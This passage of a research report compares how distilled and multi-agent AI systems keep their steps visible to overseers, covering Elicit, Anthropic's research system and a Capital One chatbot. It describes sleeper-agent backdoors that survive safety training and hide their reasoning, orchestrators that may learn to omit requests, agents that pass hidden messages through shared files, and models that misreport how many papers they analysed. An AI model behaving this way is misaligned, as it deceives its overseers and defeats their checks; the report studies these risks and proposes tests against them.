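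*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the effect is. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones alone. If the effect depends on LoRA, a developer could reduce the risk by choosing another training method. The dispute is harder to settle for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the 2026 paper concentrates on open models. Until somebody settles it, developers have reason to test a student for traits absent from its training data, at least when they fine-tune with LoRA or through a service that doesn't disclose its method.

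The older *Sleeper Agents* (2024) examined behaviour that was in the model before distillation. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the input, and then to pursue a harmful aim. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived further training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training meant to remove it. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger and so at hiding the behaviour. Some of the models had learned to write out deceptive reasoning before they acted, and the behaviour persisted after that reasoning was removed.

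This last result matters most for distillation, because training a model to answer without its written reasoning can remove the evidence of a harmful plan but leave the harmful behaviour. Comparing the new model with the old one on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the problem, since both behave well unless the trigger is present.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment shows how persistent such behaviour can be, not how often it arises. Keeping the steps external doesn't fix a model that already responds to a hidden trigger. But a call that receives only one paragraph is less likely to contain the trigger, and a fixed final rule limits what the model can do if the trigger is there.

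### Compiling the skill into a program

A low-compute replacement for a slow system can be an ordinary computer program instead of a network. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write such programs, which then run without any model. The programs play simple games or control simulated machines in 27 standard tasks, such as Pong, landing a spacecraft and making a jointed figure walk. For each task, the language model starts from a weak but working program. It proposes a revision, gets the results of trial runs, and keeps the revision if the score improves. Separate trials with different random conditions measure the final program's performance.

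Having a language model choose every move directly can be extremely slow. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the model earned a perfect score by lasting the full 500 steps, but that one game took more than nine hours of waiting for replies and 3.3 million tokens of output. The finished programs completed all the tests for all 27 tasks in about a minute and a half on a desktop computer's processor.

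On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting programs averaged 0.204 and the best set, written by Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains a neural network, averaged 0.656, and only five of the ten language models beat it. PPO had one training run of limited length per task, so more training might close the gap. Building the best set took 23 hours and 86 million input tokens, while PPO took about five hours.

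Zheng and colleagues concede that this isn't distillation in the usual sense, because the program is optimized for a higher score and never learns to match a teacher's outputs. They argue that the model's knowledge still matters, and they have some evidence. When they kept the same model running the experiments and changed only the model that proposed the strategies, the average score fell from 0.718 to about 0.64 with the two weaker models.

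An overseer can open the resulting program and read it. The benchmark's rules make this more useful, because a program may not import other software, read files, use the network, load pretrained weights or look up stored answers for particular test conditions. A reader can therefore rule out a lot before understanding any of the strategy. Because the score decides which revisions are kept, a program might still exploit a flaw in the simulator, but the exploit would have to be somewhere in the code.

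Zheng and colleagues call the programs' logic explicit and interpretable, but their experiments measure scores and speed, not whether a person can follow the code. How easy the code is to follow probably varies by task. A rule for when to take another card at blackjack is easy to check, but a program that controls the 17 joints of a simulated human could be short and still depend on dozens of tuned constants that a reader couldn't interpret. The best programs also scored much lower on tasks of that kind (0.633) than on tasks with a fixed list of moves (0.864).

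The larger limit is that these tasks come with a score and a situation described in a few numbers, and most questions people ask a language model have neither. Ordinary code can still handle some narrow questions about text, as Ought's keyword search did. Someone who has read the search's rules can also predict which kinds of paper it will misjudge and send those to the slower system.

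## What deployed systems keep visible and what they pay

Companies that sell AI systems have to balance readable steps against their customers' need for speed. This section compares which steps each system runs separately, who can read them, what they cost, and which parts the developer trained together. The main cases are Elicit, the Research feature of Anthropic's Claude, and a chatbot from the American bank Capital One. Almost everything known about them comes from the companies themselves.

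### Elicit's fixed steps

Elicit, the research assistant for which Ought built the placebo recipe, is now a company, still run by Stuhlmüller and Byun. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller said that two years earlier Elicit could search for papers and summarise them. Over the next year or so it gained a fixed sequence of steps for systematic reviews, which gather all the evidence on a question by a method stated in advance. It now also has agents that plan their own work.

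Elicit's systematic review workflow is the part of the product closest to Ought's recipes. It searches for papers, screens them, extracts data from those that pass and writes a report. Elicit redesigned it in May 2026 to follow PRISMA 2020, the reporting standard for such reviews. The program records a supporting quote for every screening decision and a reason for every exclusion, and it links each extracted value to the passage, table or figure it came from. When Elicit launched the workflow in 2025, it explained that users can rerun or change any step, or export its results as a spreadsheet. The company still lists process supervision among its "long-held beliefs".

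These quotes are useful even if they don't reveal how the model reached its answer. A reader who opens the quoted passage can confirm that a trial had 240 participants, wherever the model got the number. A quote does less to justify excluding a paper, because the reader also needs to know that nothing else in the paper would have changed the decision.

There are also many exclusions to read, since one review can cover 40,000 papers. Elicit reports that its abstract screening keeps 97% of the relevant papers and rejects 93% of the irrelevant ones. Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant. Screening would wrongly exclude six of those 200, leaving them among 9,120 exclusions, each with its reason and quote. Someone who read 500 exclusions at random would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one of the six. Elicit also lets a person act as second reviewer for every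 paper, which would catch more of these errors but use up much of the time the software saved.

### A program that the agent writes

Elicit (2025) released the first version of its Research Agent in December 2025. By March 2026 the agent was the main entry point to the product. At the end of September, Elicit (2026) announced that its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data were becoming skills within the agent. Systematic reviews remain available as a fixed workflow.

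Elicit has therefore moved to longer and more flexible runs, but it still decomposes the work. According to Stuhlmüller, the agent writes a program in a small language that Elicit designed, and the program calls other agents, for example to screen every paper in a list and then extract data from each. Byun said the aim is to treat the 9,999th document the same way as the fifth. The model chooses the steps, but it can't skip any of them unnoticed once the program is running.

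In an informal test, Stuhlmüller's team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. He said the usual reply was an apology from a model that had not done what it was told. He gave no counts and didn't report Elicit's result separately, so the evidence is only anecdotal. A program that loops over a list of papers would prevent any model from skipping some of them, and a trace showing 60 calls for 100 papers would reveal the omission.

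The guarantee covers only whether the calls happened, not their quality. If the agent writes a poor screening criterion, the program will still apply it to all 10,000 documents.

Stuhlmüller also gave the example of asking whether any paper refutes a certain claim, where the record matters more than usual. If such a paper exists, the model can show it to the reader, who needs nothing else. But the only evidence for "no" is the search itself, including where the model looked and how it judged each candidate.

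He puts more weight on records of what a model did than on its written thoughts, which OpenAI no longer shows to most customers. If a model describes the conclusions of a new paper but its tool calls show that it never opened the methods section, a reader knows that the description is based on too little of the paper, whatever the model wrote about its reasoning. This evidence remains available even as readable chains of thought become rarer, but it shows only what the model read, not how the model interpreted it.

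Users of Elicit's agent can follow a run as it happens and see which sources the agent consults. When a question splits into independent parts, such as one for each of several competing drugs, the agent can run up to ten subagents at once, and users can open each one's session. Elicit's help page for the agent doesn't mention the program's code or the exact prompts, both of which ICE showed to Ought's developers.

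Byun has become less keen on reading traces from start to finish. She said working on ICE taught her that this is an inefficient way to find a mistake and doesn't scale. She would rather test whether a conclusion changes when an input changes, or whether two claims contradict each other. Such tests can reveal a problem without anyone reading thousands of calls. Separate steps are still useful afterwards for finding the call that caused it.

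Stuhlmüller wants to keep accumulated knowledge outside the network too. When a friend had cancer, he searched for relevant papers and still had about 5,000 after filtering, and he doubted that a model could reason coherently about them in one long context. Elicit is trying to have models build tables, causal diagrams and other explicit records that people can inspect and later runs can update. He calls this an unsolved research problem, particularly keeping the records consistent with each other.

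### What Elicit's customers pay for

Elicit used to sell a fixed number of reports and reviews a month. In July 2026 it began replacing these with a single pool of monthly usage, because an agent's jobs vary so much in size. Longer documents, more extraction columns and full-text screening all use more of the pool. Running subagents in parallel gives a faster answer but uses just as much of the pool, as one would expect, since it shortens the critical path without reducing the number of calls.

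Users also choose one of five effort levels, from "Fastest" to "Smartest". The level controls how many sources the agent reads, how far it follows a lead and how much it checks its own reasoning. The cheapest plan includes only the lowest level, which has the least checking.

Elicit says that its middle and highest levels usually reach the same main conclusion. The highest level is more likely to detect, for example, that several publications report on the same participants and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate studies would. Grading only the conclusion would give little credit for this extra work.

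### Anthropic's parallel researchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a more open-ended design. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory so it isn't lost if the agent's context exceeds 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents that search in parallel, each in its own context, and return condensed findings. The lead agent decides whether more searches are needed. When it has finished, a citation agent searches the documents for a passage that supports each claim in the report.

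Because the system adds citations last, they show that a source supports a claim but not that the claim came from that source. That is enough to check whether the claim is true, but finding out why the report left something out requires the subagents' own records, since a subagent may have dropped the relevant passage before it reached the lead agent.

Anthropic reports that this system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. This is a relative gain, so if the maximum score was 100%, the single agent scored at most 53%. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The subagents divided the companies among themselves, while the single agent searched them one at a time and failed.

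The extra tokens may explain much of the gain. Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The gain therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments at equal budgets, in which a single context mostly did better on tasks that didn't require fetching new information.

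Poor delegation wasted some of those tokens. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. When the lead agent told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then added rules to the prompts: one agent with 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2–4 subagents with 10–15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

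Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish, so one slow subagent could delay the whole process.

Anthropic's developers added full tracing because users complained that the agents missed obvious information and nobody could tell why. To protect privacy, they monitor the agents' patterns of decisions and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations. Such monitoring could show that 50 subagents were working on a simple question, but not that one of them had misread a web page. The customer is often the only person entitled to read everything, but in its account Anthropic promises the customer a report with citations, not the subagents' records.

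Some faults show up only across many runs. Human testers noticed that early agents kept choosing websites designed to rank highly in search results over academic papers and other authoritative sources. Automated tests had missed this, and Anthropic fixed it by adding guidance on source quality to the prompts.

The developers coordinated the agents mostly through prompts like these, which they judged largely by results. They couldn't prescribe the right steps in advance, because one run might properly use three sources and another ten. So they had a language model grade each report for accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. They also found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. This supports Vendrov's doubt that a large composition stays easy to reason about, even when every message in it is in plain English.

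### Later orchestrators

By 2026 developers could get this arrangement ready-made. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a version in which the main agent can message subagents and interrupt them while they work, which Anthropic's lead agent couldn't do in 2025. Messages sent mid-task make the record harder to follow, because a subagent's answer may depend on them as well as on its first instructions. OpenAI advises developers to use subagents for independent tasks and to keep short or dependent steps in the main agent. Stuhlmüller mentioned that Anthropic had recently launched a workflows feature that seemed similar to Elicit's programs, although he hadn't followed it closely.

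Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further with the "agent swarm" in its Kimi K2.5 model by training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. A developer can still list the subagents and read the orchestrator's request to each one. But rewards for good results shaped those requests, a worry that Stuhlmüller and Byun raised about WebGPT's searches. The orchestrator may have learned to leave some requests out. Developers could look for these omissions by running the same questions through a human-written decomposition and checking which of its subquestions never appear in the orchestrator's requests.

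### Capital One's five agents on one small model

*Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for car buyers that keeps its steps separate and still aims to reply in under a second. An "understander" works out what the customer wants. A planner writes an executable plan, an evaluator checks it and can send it back, an executor runs it, and an explainer turns the result into a reply. All five use the same model with different instructions, memory and tools.

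The system originally ran on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and several calls in a row took several seconds. Dashore and colleagues measured the 90th-percentile delay, the time within which nine out of ten requests finish.

| Model behind the agents | 90th-percentile delay | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 3.92 s | 1.46 |
| Distilled, 10 billion parameters | 1.69 s | 3.40 |
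| Distilled, with 8-bit numbers | 1.60 s | 3.66 |
| Distilled, with 8-bit numbers and a draft model | 0.92 s | 6.54 |

Distillation cut the delay from 3.92 to 1.69 seconds. Adding a draft model and storing the model's numbers in 8 bits cut it further to 0.92 seconds. Most of that second reduction came from the draft model, since 8-bit storage alone saved only 0.09 seconds. The "4.48×" speed-up that Dashore and colleagues advertise refers to queries per second, while the delay fell by a factor of about 4.3. They don't specify whether the delay covers one call or a customer's whole request, which makes a big difference in a system that runs several calls in sequence.

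A draft model, which is much smaller than the main model, predicts the next few tokens. The main model checks these predictions together and keeps those consistent with its own, so in principle the text is the same as it would have produced alone. Using a draft model cut the delay by more than 40% without removing a step. A developer can try this before considering whether to distil the separate steps into one network. A draft model would also speed up the distilled network, but a customer who already waits less than a second may not care about the difference in speed between the two systems.

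The distillation also kept the intermediate steps. Dashore and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter system through 7,172 conversations with simulated customers and saved every intermediate prompt and output. A stronger model corrected the outputs, and Capital One's student trained on 495,772 of the resulting examples. It learned to write a plan when given the planner's input and to judge one when given the evaluator's, so the plan still exists as code that a person or a program can inspect. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, had discarded the intermediate text and trained only on final answers.

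The student did better than its teacher as planner and understander, and it passed all 120 ten-turn test scenarios. But the conversations used to score the individual roles came from the same kind of simulation as the training examples, so those scores are weak evidence of how it would handle customers who behave in ways the simulator didn't anticipate.

One network now performs all the roles, whereas Stuhlmüller and Byun had suggested distilling each module into its own network. If training gave the planner a blind spot, the evaluator may well share it. Dashore and colleagues warn that the student inherits the biases of its teacher and of the model that corrected the examples. To address errors that the correcting model missed, they wrote 1,000 pairs of good and bad responses by hand.

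To save time, the system also skips some checks. The evaluator applies fixed rules and can also use the language model to judge a plan, but the system skips the model's judgement when the plan scores low on a measure of code complexity, as most plans in real traffic do. This is a sensible way to save time, and anyone can read the rule. However, a short plan can still be wrong, and a check based on complexity wouldn't flag a single line that cancels another customer's appointment for closer inspection.

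Training on this scale costs far more than the $2,000 of fine-tuning in the earlier break-even example. Before the student learned any roles, it trained on about 5 trillion tokens of general and car-related text, using 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips. If training took six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, and the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that stage lasted about two weeks, or some 670,000 chip-hours. Only a company with very heavy traffic, or with other uses for the model, could recover the cost.

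The developers must retrain the draft model whenever the prompts or business rules change; otherwise its guesses get worse. When they fine-tuned all the student's weights, it overfitted to the prompts it had seen and adapted poorly to new ones, so they used LoRA instead. If hidden traits pass from teacher to student because of LoRA, avoiding LoRA could be a defence, but this team would have lost the flexibility they needed.

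Dashore and colleagues call the chatbot "deployed" and describe the 70-billion-parameter model as the production teacher, but they don't explicitly say that customers now talk to the smaller model.

### Comparing the systems

| System | Separate steps | Who can read them | Cost | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit systematic review | Search, screening, extraction, report | Users, with quotes and reasons | Share of a monthly pool | Has dedicated screening and extraction models |
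| Elicit Research Agent | Steps of a program that the agent writes | Users can see sources and open subagents' sessions | Share of the same pool, depending on effort | Unclear |
| Anthropic Research (2025) | Lead agent, subagents, citation agent | Developers, with privacy limits | About 15 times the tokens of a chat | Coordination adjusted mainly through prompts |
| Capital One chatbot | Five roles | Developers saved every step in simulation | 0.92 s at the 90th percentile | All roles in one model |

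"Unclear" reflects Elicit's conflicting descriptions. Stuhlmüller said that Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mainly for efficiency, and isn't training a model to reason better on hard-to-check tasks. But in August 2026 Elicit told users that "models are trained on BioDecisionBench", its own benchmark of decisions in drug development. Elicit may be using "trained" loosely, because its *BioDecisionBench* attributes the agent's advantage to a procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first rewrites it.

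The agent scored 76.6% on the benchmark, against 68.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In preliminary tests without the critique and rewrite, it had no advantage over other systems. This is some evidence that a separate critic helps, but Elicit wrote both the guidance and the 40 tasks. It based the tasks on past reasoning failures in the life sciences. Elicit also didn't match computing budgets or give the rival models the same guidance. If the models did train on these tasks, the comparison would be much weaker evidence.

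None of the three companies tested its system against the relevant alternative. Capital One didn't train one model to do the work of all five agents in a single call, and Anthropic didn't give a single agent the same number of tokens. Companies also choose which systems to write about, and a team that dropped its separate steps because they were too slow has little reason to publish. These cases show that external steps can work in a commercial product, sometimes very quickly, but not how often they would be the better choice. The companies also don't report how often someone finds a mistake by reading the recorded steps, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

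### Checking that isolated calls are isolated

A trace is complete only if the developer records every channel through which the calls communicate. Agents with separate contexts can still leave each other messages if their tools let them write to the same folder or website, and a trace of prompts and replies may omit those messages.

Developers can test for such leaks by putting a random phrase into one subagent's input and searching for it in the other subagents' inputs, shared files and outgoing network requests. This won't catch an agent that passes information on in different words, so it is safer to give each subagent its own storage and record everything it sends out. A call that only has to decide whether a paragraph describes a placebo doesn't need any tools, and without them it can pass on information only through its reply.
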